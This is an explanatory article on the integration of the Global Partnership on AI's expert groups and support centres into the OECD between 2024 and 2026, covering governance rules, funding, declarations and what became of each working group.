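# How the expert working groups of the Global Partnership on AI were merged into the OECD, 2024–2025

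## GPAI's working groups and the Montreal and Paris centres, 2020–2023

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body that produces policy analysis and standards for its member governments, hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start. GPAI had its own experts, rules for them and support centres in Montreal and Paris, while the OECD had a separate group of AI experts. In July 2024 the two organisations joined their AI work in an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name, with a plan to combine the two groups of experts.

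### The founding

The project began in June 2018, when Canada held the G7 presidency and France was next in line. Shortly before that year's summit, the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate Trudeau published, the panel was to be a common reference point for AI research. It would write reports at its members' request, and its analysis would "guide AI policy development".

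The French government's draft organisation chart, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, already included the steering committee, working groups and yearly plenary of experts that GPAI later used, but it had one secretariat and no centres. Macron announced the centres in October 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. One would be in Montreal and the other in Paris, under Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology.

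The United States stayed out until 2020. Andrew Wyckoff, who ran the OECD's science and technology directorate at the time, writes in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that it joined to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. He says it also wanted the OECD as host, to keep the work close to the OECD's own, and a name that did not recall the UN's climate panel. Wyckoff puts the Canadian G7 presidency in 2017 and the French one in 2018, but they were in 2018 and 2019. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) confirms the Canadian date, and GPAI's expert report for 2022 confirms both.

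GPAI's ambition had shifted by the time it launched. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the UK government, the members promised to support research and "applied activities" and credited the OECD with "international AI policy leadership", a division of roles that later caused trouble.

### Four groups and one assembly of experts

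GPAI's experts worked in four groups. The responsible AI group looked for ways to put ethical principles into practice, such as audits, certification and methods for reducing bias. The data governance group dealt with how people collect, share and protect the data that AI systems learn from, including rights beyond privacy. The future of work group studied what AI does to jobs and working conditions. The innovation and commercialisation group tried to help companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, adopt AI. In 2022 GPAI counted 64 experts from 25 countries in the responsible AI group, plus 11 observers, and 43 people in the data governance group, including six observers. The future of work group had 34 experts in 2021, of whom 25 were scientists, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2021).

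Every expert also belonged to the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), which met at least once a year at the GPAI summit. The MEG wrote an annual report, suggested themes for the next year and reviewed the working groups' outputs before they went to governments. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), it had 150 members in 2023, of whom 56 percent came from science, 21 percent from industry, 8 percent from civil society and 2 percent from trade unions.

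GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers approved in Tokyo that November, contains the fullest statement of the rules. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply directly. The Executive Council, which included officials from all member governments, appointed experts on the Steering Committee's recommendation. Experts served three-year terms as individuals, without pay, and did not need to come from a member country. Their total could not exceed six times the number of members, or 150 when GPAI had 25 members.

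GPAI admitted no self-nominated experts until 2021, when it took on 15 after a competition run by the Montreal and Paris centres, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The expected workload was six to eight hours a month.

A project went through several hands before work started:

1. The government next in line to chair GPAI proposed themes for the coming year, drawing on the MEG's suggestions, and ministers approved them.
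2. The working groups proposed projects to the Steering Committee.
3. The Steering Committee assembled the proposals into a work plan, consulting the group concerned if it wanted changes.
4. The Executive Council approved the plan.
5. The working group chose at least three experts to lead each project.

Governments controlled who joined the working groups and what the groups worked on, but had much less control over what they concluded. Although the experts had to show drafts to governments for comment, the project leads approved the final text, which carried a disclaimer stating whose views it contained.

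The Steering Committee had five government seats and six non-government seats until the 2022 revision of the terms gave each side six. The government seats went to GPAI's current, outgoing and incoming chairs, two other members, and one emerging or developing country. The non-government seats went to the MEG's chair and one expert each from science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority, so with all twelve seats filled, either side needed at least two votes from the other to win.

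### Montreal, Paris and later Tokyo

The Montreal centre took the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre took those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*. The Montreal centre soon became known as CEIMIA, the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence. Canada had pledged up to 10 million dollars over five years for the centre and GPAI, and Quebec another 5 million. CEIMIA was a separate organisation, and the Canadian and Quebec governments appointed two of its nine board members, according to Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute's Executive Director- Ashley Casovan Elected to CEIMIA Board*. The Paris centre was part of Inria and gave its two groups logistical, technical and scientific support, according to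 the OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on innovation*.

The Tokyo centre was added after those in Montreal and Paris. In November 2023 the MEG still directed would-be contributors only to the first two. By June 2024 GPAI had listed a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), in the concept note for its merger with the OECD (GPAI, 2024).

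Formally, the centres had the modest job of providing "operational and administrative assistance". They planned meetings, helped with projects, hired contractors, and ran the elections for the MEG's chair and the experts' seats on the Steering Committee. They could also accept money for projects. The secretariat at the OECD served the governments' side of GPAI, and the GPAI terms expressly excluded it from the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The only permanent staff with a mandate to help on substance therefore worked for two nationally funded institutions.

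### The OECD's parallel set

The OECD convened AI experts before GPAI existed. Its first expert group drafted the proposal for the OECD AI Principles of May 2019, the non-binding standards that GPAI adopted as its foundation. The OECD then built on that group to create ONE AI, an informal advisory network that first met in 2020. When GPAI launched, the news site Science|Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* that the OECD already had its own experts advising members on policy.

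This network's official counterpart is the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), made up mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy. AIGO oversees the OECD's AI work programme and reports to the Digital Policy Committee. According to the OECD, it builds on an earlier expert group on national AI policies, which operated from February 2020 to March 2022. ONE AI gives AIGO outside advice and has no decision-making role.

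| | GPAI | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials | Executive Council | AIGO |
| Experts | MEG | ONE AI |
| Subject groups, June 2024 | Responsible AI; data governance; future of work; innovation and commercialisation | AI data and privacy; AI index; AI risk and accountability; AI futures; AI incidents; compute and climate |
| Who selects experts | Governments nominate or candidates apply; the Executive Council appoints | Governments, the European Commission and stakeholder bodies nominate; the OECD Secretariat adds others |
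| Staff support for experts | National centres | OECD Secretariat |

GPAI and the OECD overlapped more in their structures than in their subjects. Both had people working on data and privacy, and responsible AI is hard to separate from AI risk. But none of the six ONE AI groups was devoted to work or small business, and none of the four GPAI groups tracked AI incidents. Both organisations recognised the risk of duplication. Partly to avoid it, GPAI's terms invited the OECD into every working group. GPAI also had representatives in ONE AI, and the two organisations produced a joint report on the environmental impact of AI computing. Governments that belonged to both still had to fund two structures and find experts for each.

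### What went wrong, according to Wyckoff

In his September 2024 Brookings commentary, Wyckoff bluntly diagnoses the problems of GPAI's first four years, but he is hardly a neutral observer. His Brookings page credits him with overseeing the creation of the OECD's AI working party and the hosting of GPAI. He retired in July 2023, according to his OECD page. He therefore knew both organisations from the inside, and his conclusion that joining the OECD would fix GPAI's problems favours his former employer.

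His first complaint is about control. He argues that Canada and France really wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and that they designed the centres so that two countries organised all the substantive work. This left other members feeling little ownership and other institutions with no clear way to contribute. The rules support his point about staffing, but they fit less well with his claim that the centres "oversee" the groups, since the groups elected their own co-chairs and all members approved the projects. A single government could also block a centre's plan for a significant collaboration with an outside funder or partner. The 2022 terms allowed other countries' national AI institutes to support individual projects, but they came more than two years after the launch, and the Executive Council still had to write the procedures.

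The same design caused the funding problem. Wyckoff writes that governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre, and that GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. He blames the resulting uncertainty for high staff turnover. He estimates that a new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The GPAI experts' own 2023 report supports much of this. Canada and France provided the base funding for projects, and new proposals for 2024 needed extra money. But "nearly impossible" is probably too strong, because a year earlier the experts had reported significant British funding for a catalogue of data useful for reaching net-zero emissions, and a partnership with Singapore to test privacy-enhancing technologies.

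Wyckoff thinks the confusion over GPAI's mission did the most damage. Experts joined believing that they would make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials in places like the OECD and that GPAI should supply practical tools. He says this left experts frustrated and produced few useful outputs. The founding documents make the misunderstanding plausible. An expert who had read the 2018 mandate would have expected to guide policy, whereas under GPAI's 2022 terms the organisation was to focus on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Those terms still allowed projects to inform policy-making and groups to make practical recommendations. In their 2022 report, the experts advised governments to consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or industry guidelines.

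### The experts' own account

GPAI's experts described a far more productive organisation in their annual reports, which came out before Wyckoff's commentary but contradict its charge of few useful outputs. In the 2022 report, the responsible AI group described a method for social media companies to study whether their recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and violent extremist content, without exposing personal data or trade secrets. The group said it had persuaded two international forums, the Christchurch Call and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, to pursue pilot projects. Other teams published a roadmap on AI and climate change and reviewed how data trusts, institutions that manage data on behalf of a community, might work in practice.

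The MEG counted 18 projects for 2023. Its chair, Inma Martinez, wrote that the experts had presented some of their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that parts of it had been included in executive orders and AI directives. She did not name the orders or directives, so the claim is hard to assess.

There is better evidence that the group could move quickly. After the release of ChatGPT, American officials asked for a rapid analysis of generative AI, and in May 2023 the MEG held a town hall on the subject with member governments. Days later, G7 leaders called on GPAI to run practical projects for their Hiroshima process on advanced AI. In September, the centres and the MEG brought 80 participants from 18 countries to Montreal for a two-day workshop, an idea CEIMIA had been pushing for years. Participants came up with 44 initiatives. The organisers had also planned a track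 on climate change, one of GPAI's four official priorities, but cancelled it because too few people signed up.

Most of these figures measure activity and give little evidence of whether any government changed what it did. The experts seem to have worried about this too. In 2022 they mainly asked governments for a closer relationship, in which members would "adopt" projects by joining their steering groups or paying to expand them. Joanna Shields, then the MEG's chair, urged governments to trust the experts and listen to them. The experts made much the same request a year later, when they were looking for governments to sponsor the 12 new projects among the 25 in the 2024 work plan. The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was then about to run out.

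## The negotiations and the design of the merger, 2023 to July 2024

The hosting agreement, a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a new one that year but failed. They then extended the old agreement to 30 June 2024 to allow time to agree on a permanent structure. GPAI's concept note for the merger, the main record of these events, does not explain why the negotiations failed.

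When ministers met in New Delhi that December, they promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". They reaffirmed their commitment to the values in the OECD's AI recommendation and listed the OECD, the G7, the G20 and UN bodies among the forums to work with. They gave no public hint of a merger, but they welcomed a proposal from GPAI's chair to set up a small working group on the partnership's future.

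### Two options, then one

The working group started with 18 of GPAI's 29 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it presented two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could create a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. Both options would end the arrangement in place since 2020, in which GPAI was a separate organisation with a secretariat at the OECD. The first would also have required GPAI to find a new host in less than four months.

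The Executive Council chose the joint body at the same meeting. According to GPAI's note, the Council asked the working group to keep the GPAI brand, include a wide range of countries, make sure the operation served its members, and make it easier to work with experts and produce different kinds of output.

On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on the condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the centres. The note does not record what members found unclear, but they probably asked because the centres' main job was to support GPAI's expert groups, and the OECD already had staff who did this for its own groups. After the secretariat posted a new version on 7 June, one unnamed member asked for further clarifications, mainly about equal treatment of members and control of the budget. Both points mattered most to countries outside the OECD, because the partnership they were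 about to join would be run under OECD rules.

The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June to comment in writing, and silence counted as approval. The hosting arrangement expired on 30 June, so ministers had little time to reopen the text.

India chaired GPAI in 2024 but is not an OECD member. According to Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid to make* (2024), its technology ministry had spent six months negotiating to bring OECD countries into GPAI and to give the Global South a larger part in AI regulation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources instead described the deal as integrating GPAI "into the OECD structure", which fits the operating rules better. Membership also fell well short of India's hopes. Firstpost reported a plan to reach 65 countries by February, but the OECD counted only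 46 in February 2026.

### The New Delhi declaration

Ministers announced the integrated partnership at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. It brought together the 38 OECD countries and six GPAI members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part.

In the declaration (GPAI 2024), ministers promised that all members would participate equally in the partnership's activities and decisions. They committed to an "active role" for the centres and to merging the MEG and ONE AI into "a single expert community". They annexed the concept note, which contains the operational details. They also recalled their earlier commitment to GPAI's "unique and independent identity", even though they were announcing that it would operate under OECD rules.

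EU member states approved the declaration and the concept note on 26 July, three weeks after the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) calls both texts "non-binding instruments", so the experts' and centres' new rights were politically agreed but not legally binding.

The name also caused confusion, so GPAI ministers confirmed in their Belgrade declaration of December 2024 that the whole initiative was officially called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024).

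### Who decides and who observes

Under GPAI's note, member governments make the partnership's decisions in the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year. They adopt the programme of work and budget, admit new members, and approve reports for publication. They decide by consensus, so one government's objection can hold up a report or the admission of a new member. GPAI's old councils could settle most contested questions by a two-thirds vote.

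Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community attend the Plenary as observers, as do the three centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups. Observers can speak but do not take part in decisions. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still describes their position this way.

The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's work and meets perhaps once a month. Its members include interested governments, the same outside groups, the centres and the expert co-chairs. Any member can propose projects or other agenda items, but the group cannot make decisions. Ministers meet as the Council, normally once a year, to set the partnership's general direction and endorse what the Plenary has done. Whoever chairs the Plenary also chairs the Steering Group and the Council, and is expected to pay for the Council meeting.

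For the rest of 2024, the Steering Group was to combine the governments on GPAI's old Steering Committee with those on the bureau that led AIGO. GPAI's note lists five governments from the Steering Committee and 14 from the bureau, counting the EU as a government. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were on both lists, so the combined total was 16. Only India and Serbia came from outside the OECD. France, which had co-founded GPAI, was on neither list, although Inria had a seat as host of the Paris centre.

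India and the Slovak Republic, whose representative chaired AIGO, were to lead the Plenary together until the end of the year. Serbia would then take over with a co-chair chosen by the Plenary. The Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and Serbia and the Slovak Republic became co-chairs for 2025, according to GPAI's (2025) record of the December Council meeting.

### One community of experts

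The concept note is much less detailed about how to combine the experts. The OECD Secretariat was to contact everyone in the MEG and ONE AI, then review their ten groups for gaps and duplication in consultation with the Steering Group. GPAI did not specify which groups would continue. The groups would resume meeting in September, and the Plenary would receive an update before the end of the year.

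Member governments nominate experts to the new community, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, sectors, regions and genders. Nominations are open all year. The note contains no equivalent of GPAI's three-year terms or its cap on the number of experts, but it also provides no way for people to nominate themselves.

ONE AI was clearly the model for the new community. The note describes the community in much the same way as the OECD describes ONE AI, including the "on the ground" perspective that experts are supposed to provide. Both include the officials who design and carry out national AI strategies.

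That July, the OECD (2024) issued terms of reference for ONE AI, which GPAI's experts were joining. Under these terms, the OECD Secretariat nominates each group's co-chairs and selects them in consultation with member countries and experts. Participants serve for one year at a time, and renewal depends partly on their attendance. They need to contribute only about two and a half hours a month, compared with the six to eight that GPAI expected. The Secretariat drafts the reports, which should accurately reflect the group's deliberations. If the experts cannot agree, it can still use their discussions in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

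These terms applied to ONE AI and not automatically to the merged community. The concept note departed from them by ruling out time limits on participation. But it contained no replacement for most of the other rules, so the OECD's existing practice was the obvious fallback.

### The centres' place

The centres gained formal representation they had lacked under GPAI's old terms, which described them only as support for the experts. Each received a seat on the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary. They could propose practical projects, host events and lead initiatives, including a "Lab, Incubator, and Academy" that GPAI mentions in the note without describing.

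The centres had been the experts' main source of staff support. The new design made the OECD Secretariat responsible for coordinating the experts and writing documents with them. The centres could still support projects, but the official process no longer depended on them.

Every member could also designate national AI institutes, which were public or non-profit research bodies, to join the expert community and help carry out projects in their own regions. This partly answered the complaint that two countries ran all the substantive work, without formally taking anything away from the existing centres. There were no plans for additional centres, though members could consider them later.

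### Two routes for a project

A project could go ahead either as part of the partnership's official programme of work or outside it. For a report in the programme, GPAI's note sets out these steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on it.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The Secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
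5. The Plenary asks for changes or approves and declassifies the report, which clears it for publication.
6. The Secretariat publishes it on a GPAI page hosted by the OECD, with both organisations' logos.

Events and databases follow shorter versions of this process. For an event, the Secretariat prepares the agenda, informs the Steering Group and the Plenary, and later shares a summary. For a database, it presents a proposal to both bodies and asks the Plenary for comments before the launch.

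An annex to the note covers projects that experts develop outside the programme, with or without a centre's help. The experts must tell member governments about a proposed project through the Secretariat, and governments then have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of GPAI's name. The work appears under an affiliated brand, with a design that links it to GPAI but distinguishes it from official work. These projects receive no money from GPAI's budget.

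Suppose a group of experts wants to build a tool to help small companies choose AI software. If the Plenary includes it in its programme, the tool can carry the GPAI name, but governments must approve the result. The experts can also go ahead without the Plenary's approval, but then they have to find the money and use the other brand. The annex does not explain what happens if a government objects during the three weeks. Governments may only comment, which sounds weaker than their old veto over the centres' outside collaborations, but few experts would want to use a GPAI brand against a government's wishes.

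The note also has detailed procedures for official reports, events and databases, but none for practical projects such as pilots or software tools. Centres could propose these to the Plenary, but for the process the note refers them to the annex, which covers work outside the programme. A practical project could probably still become official, but it was easier to run one outside the programme, where there was no shared funding. This was a change for GPAI, whose 2022 terms committed it to "applied projects".

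### Who pays

The OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD countries contribute, was to provide most of the Secretariat's money. Members that did not already pay into that budget would owe an annual fee, initially EUR 20,000. Their earlier contribution to GPAI's secretariat had been EUR 54,000, according to GPAI's note. OECD countries that had never joined GPAI became members without paying a separate fee.

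The fees were small compared with the cost of an international secretariat. If all six members from outside the OECD paid, they would bring in EUR 120,000 a year. The old contributions would have come to almost EUR 1.6 million a year if each of GPAI's 29 members had paid EUR 54,000. The new arrangement therefore depended financially on the OECD's own budget, supplemented by any voluntary contributions. Because it used OECD financial rules, members did not need a new memorandum of understanding for funding, the kind of agreement they had failed to reach in 2023.

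Equal treatment does not fully extend to the budget. All members of the partnership approve its budget, but that budget is ultimately part of the OECD's overall budget. According to the OECD's ONE AI terms, the organisation's top decision-making body consists of ambassadors from its member countries and the European Commission. Non-OECD countries such as India and Brazil therefore have an equal say within the partnership but no seat on that body. The note was more specific about jobs, promising arrangements to let nationals of every member country compete for posts in the Secretariat.

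The centres remained outside the shared budget. Canada, France and Japan would continue to fund their own centres, which could still accept money or in-kind help for projects. In his Brookings commentary, Wyckoff argues that the OECD's mix of dues and voluntary contributions would give GPAI stability and flexibility. This argument is convincing when applied to the Secretariat. But the merger did not make it easier for governments to give money to another country's centre, a difficulty he had also complained about.

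### What experts gained and lost

The table compares experts' formal powers under GPAI's 2022 terms with those in the concept note.

| | GPAI before the merger | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Government nomination or self-nomination | Government nomination or Secretariat invitation |
| Length of service | Three years, renewable | No time limit |
| Votes | Half the seats on the Steering Committee | None in the Plenary; the Steering Group takes no decisions |
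| Contact with all governments | Group co-chairs could observe extended Steering Committee meetings | Group co-chairs observe the Plenary |
| Drafting reports | Experts | Secretariat, with experts |
| Final approval of reports | Experts leading the project | Plenary for official reports |

The experts' loss of control over reports probably mattered more than their loss of votes. Governments already had the final say on the work plan, but experts had decided what their own reports contained. Under the new rules, the OECD Secretariat writes official reports and any government can delay their approval. A report that criticises a member's policies is likely to be harder to get approved.

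In return, experts gained access to policymaking. Under GPAI's old terms, they were steered away from developing high-level policy, but the new community was explicitly meant to give policy advice. Wyckoff calls the merger "a direct channel" from GPAI's work to the OECD's policy recommendations and non-binding standards. In the same Brookings commentary, he notes that outside groups have had a formal place in OECD work since 2008, with access to most documents and direct discussions with governments. Experts frustrated that officials ignored GPAI's reports might have valued this access more than a vote on a committee. The arrangement was less attractive to those who valued publishing independently, because the concept note guaranteed no money for that.

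The choice of the groups' co-chairs was important because they would represent the experts before governments in the Plenary and Steering Group. GPAI's experts had elected their co-chairs, but the concept note contains no rule for choosing the new ones. If the partnership followed ONE AI's practice, the OECD Secretariat would select them.

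## Merging the expert groups, July 2024 to 2026

The partnership's Plenary was operating within five months, but the merger of the expert groups is much harder to trace, and there is no clear case of a GPAI group merging with an OECD one. GPAI's four groups finished projects from their 2024 work plan and then largely stopped publishing. At least one OECD group continued as before, and a new group formed to work on AI agents.

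In July 2024 the OECD (2024) announced an expert community "pooling the networks and groups" of both organisations. ONE AI and the MEG were still "forming a new expert community", according to a later, undated notice in the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents*. GPAI stopped updating its website, according to a notice in its *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*. The OECD copied the groups' pages to OECD.AI, its AI policy site.

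### What became of the ten groups

| Group before the merger | What happened next |
|---|---|
| GPAI: responsible AI | Published its last listed reports in November 2024 |
| GPAI: data governance | Most final reports date from November 2024; two on AI safety followed in March and June 2025 |
| GPAI: future of work | Last archived reports date from December 2024; its page now also presents OECD research |
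| GPAI: innovation and commercialisation | The only 2024 output listed is a report on a meeting that April |
| OECD: AI futures | Continued, with meetings in November 2024 and March 2025 |
| OECD: AI incidents | Kept its own page and co-chairs for a time after the announcement; later status unclear |
| OECD: AI risk and accountability | Subject still on OECD.AI in mid-2026; group's status unclear |
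| OECD: AI data and privacy | Subject still on OECD.AI in mid-2026; group's status unclear |
| OECD: AI index | Subject dropped from the site's menu, which now links to a finished index; group's status unclear |
| OECD: compute and climate | Subject renamed "AI Compute and the Environment", then "AI Compute"; group's status unclear |

The GPAI groups' last reports came out under the old rules. The OECD's page *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists that group's six final projects as work under GPAI's "previous governance". According to a disclaimer on all four groups' pages, the experts planned the reports before the merger and member governments did not approve them. At least one group, on the future of work, was still making decisions in December 2024, five months after the New Delhi summit, when it agreed to release GPAI's *Generative AI and the future of work global dialogue* (2024).

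The two safety reports, listed in the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance*, carry the same disclaimer, so the old work continued for almost a year. Other 2025 dates are less informative. OECD.AI dates its copy of the innovation group's 2023 annual report (GPAI, 2025) to 12 May 2025, which probably reflects the transfer of old material. The member list in the OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* also matches the one on GPAI's frozen site, including the two co-chairs who appear twice, so it is poor evidence of who belongs to the group now.

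The future of work group came closest to a merger, at least on the OECD's website. The OECD's *The Future of Work* page covers both the OECD's research on jobs and skills and the GPAI group's mandate, and has a heading for GPAI expert reports from 2025. But a joint page does not mean that the experts work together, and the OECD's *Archive* of the group's reports still lists the Paris centre as its contact point.

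In mid-2026 the OECD.AI menu still listed the four GPAI subjects next to the OECD's own. But the menu lists topics, including some that never had one of the ten groups, such as generative AI and AI in government, so it doesn't show that all the groups survived. An earlier menu included the AI index as a topic. The later one instead offers an index of how well countries are carrying out the OECD's AI recommendation, so the project seems to have produced what it set out to. It is unclear whether its experts still meet.

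The evidence is much better for the AI futures group, which studies how AI might develop and what governments should do about it. It first met in 2023, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), and its meeting numbers continued in sequence after the merger. The sixth meeting was in November 2024 and the seventh on 17 March 2025. The OECD (2025) names the same three co-chairs for both meetings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery.

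### The first Plenary and the Belgrade Council

The sixth meeting was an early attempt to bring the two sides together. The AI futures group met on 14 November 2024, immediately after the first Plenary, and welcomed GPAI delegates and other members of what the OECD called the "broader OECD-GPAI Expert Community". Yuko Harayama, the head of the Tokyo centre and a member of GPAI's future of work group, presented three possible projects for 2025:

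- a study of agentic AI, meaning systems that can pursue goals and act with some autonomy, including a way to classify them
- a review of "red lines", or prohibited uses of AI, in high-risk industries
- a collection of tools and good practices for making AI safe by design

Member governments were reviewing the same proposals in parallel. The experts were interested, but they broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on what it did best, building scenarios of the future. They also warned against duplicating GPAI's many current projects. Some wanted a clear process for handling disagreements and wanted publications to reflect them, which was reasonable because the Secretariat writes the partnership's official reports. Schönstein said the group planned to form sub-groups so that experts could lead work on particular topics.

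Three weeks later, on 4 December, ministers met as the Council in Belgrade. According to GPAI's record, the chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, spoke of the experts' merger as having already happened. The heads of the three centres then described the experts' activities, and Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI division, outlined possible projects for 2025. No presentation by any group's co-chair appears in the record.

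The Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) suggests that the new arrangement was less settled than Begović implied. In it, ministers supported Serbia's "continued effort to drive consensus on its new model". They also promised further work on employment, data governance, intellectual property and sustainable agriculture, which GPAI's old groups had all worked on, but did not assign this work to any group.

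The declaration required consensus, so ministers left out a proposed reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, on which members did not agree. They also did not formally adopt the declaration at the meeting, because one delegation needed more time for internal approval.

### Work plans and the missing Bratislava Council

The public record of the Belgrade meeting does not list the projects that Perset outlined, and later reports cover only parts of the 2025 work plan. The second Plenary reviewed the plan's progress in Paris on 10–12 June 2025, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). Governments met in Paris again in November to discuss that year's results and a proposed plan for 2026.

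The November meeting is also the best indication of how the experts now work. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes an expert workshop on agentic AI on 13 November and another on the centres' own projects the next day. Neither was a meeting of one of the ten old groups. This fits the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, which describes working groups "aligned with GPAI's programme of work". The old groups had proposed projects within a standing subject. If groups now form around projects that governments have approved, there is less reason to keep the old ones and no need to close them formally.

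Ministers were supposed to meet in Bratislava later that month. According to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), Slovakia had told other EU governments in May 2025 about a GPAI summit on 25–26 November. The summit would include a Council meeting and a "Bratislava Declaration" with priorities for 2026. One session was to cover GPAI's project on the safety of generative AI.

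Bratislava hosted a large AI event that week, but the GPAI Council almost certainly did not meet there. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says the event had three parts: a high-level AI summit, a meeting of ministers on AI in education, and an OECD forum on education and skills. Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised it, according to Radio Slovakia International's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025). Neither account mentions a GPAI Council, and the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* contains nothing later than Belgrade. Neither GPAI nor Slovakia seems to have explained publicly why the plan changed.

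GPAI probably held another ministerial meeting in 2025. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* describes a GPAI meeting in Paris that France hosted with Serbia and Slovakia. The article is undated, but it names Justin Trudeau as Canada's prime minister, which suggests the meeting took place in the weeks around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The OECD's list includes no declaration from this meeting.

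The Council next met on 20 February 2026, in New Delhi. Korea and Singapore chaired it as GPAI's co-chairs for 2026, a role Digital Today confirms. The long gap probably did not delay the work much, because the Plenary adopts the work programme and had already discussed the 2026 plan. But it meant ministers issued no new collective direction in the partnership's first full year.

GPAI's summary of the New Delhi meeting (GPAI, 2026) lists agentic AI among the main projects, along with better tracking of national AI policies, data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide. Countries outside the partnership are to help create the toolkit. Several of these projects build on services that the OECD already ran. The list also includes AI in agriculture, once a project of GPAI's innovation group, but the summary mentions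 none of the four old groups. Ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which raised the membership from 44 countries to 46, not counting the EU.

### Agentic AI as a joint project

The agentic AI project is the best example of the two sides working together. It started when Harayama proposed it to the AI futures group in November 2024. Participants wanted a clear definition of agentic AI, and one suggested updating the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems instead of starting from scratch.

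The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center reported that by June 2025 the project was being prepared for launch, with the centre and the OECD Secretariat jointly in charge. At the workshop that November, Harayama and Merve Hickok, a guest researcher at the centre, presented a plan to collect examples of agentic AI in practical use. Participants discussed covering more countries and subjects. The Secretariat proposed continuing the work in 2026 as an official GPAI project, separate from the projects the centres would run under the associated brand.

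The first major publication came out in February 2026, fifteen months after Harayama's proposal. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, identifies the features they most often mention, and relates those features to the OECD's definition of an AI system. It also includes data on how quickly people are adopting the technology. The OECD credits the paper to an "OECD.AI Expert Group on Agentic AI", which was not among the ten groups that entered the merger.

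An idea presented by the head of a GPAI centre became an OECD report after experts from both sides discussed it, which is roughly what the merger's designers had in mind. However, the paper is the kind of conceptual analysis the OECD was already good at. The practical part, Tokyo's collection of examples, was still being planned three months before the paper appeared, so it probably contributed little. It is also unclear how many of the new group's members came from the MEG.

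### An expert's position in practice

The most detailed rules for experts are still ONE AI's terms of reference, which are undated but refer to a committee being renamed in 2024. They do not provide for the merger and mention GPAI only as an organisation whose meetings might coincide with ONE AI's. No equivalent terms for the merged community appear to be public.

Under the OECD's terms, experts are volunteers who normally pay for their own travel. A group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Its co-chairs spend three to five hours a month preparing and leading the work. The groups cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name. They aim for full consensus but can settle for "rough consensus", which requires the support of more than half the participants.

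Experts from the MEG faced two less obvious changes. First, GPAI's experts served as individuals, whereas a place in ONE AI usually depends on a person's job. If an expert changes employer, the Secretariat and the body that nominated the expert decide whether to keep or replace them. Second, ONE AI's experts may not use a group's discussions or documents for other purposes. The Secretariat can publish a summary of a meeting, but it can attribute remarks only if the speaker agrees.

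The one-year terms can be compatible with the concept note, in which GPAI foresaw no time limits for experts, because ONE AI sets no maximum number of renewals. An expert could stay indefinitely but would still face a review every year. According to the OECD's undated description of the network, governments and outside groups also renew or replace their representatives annually. Yearly renewal therefore looks like the more likely practice, but there is no direct evidence that the OECD applied it to people from the MEG.

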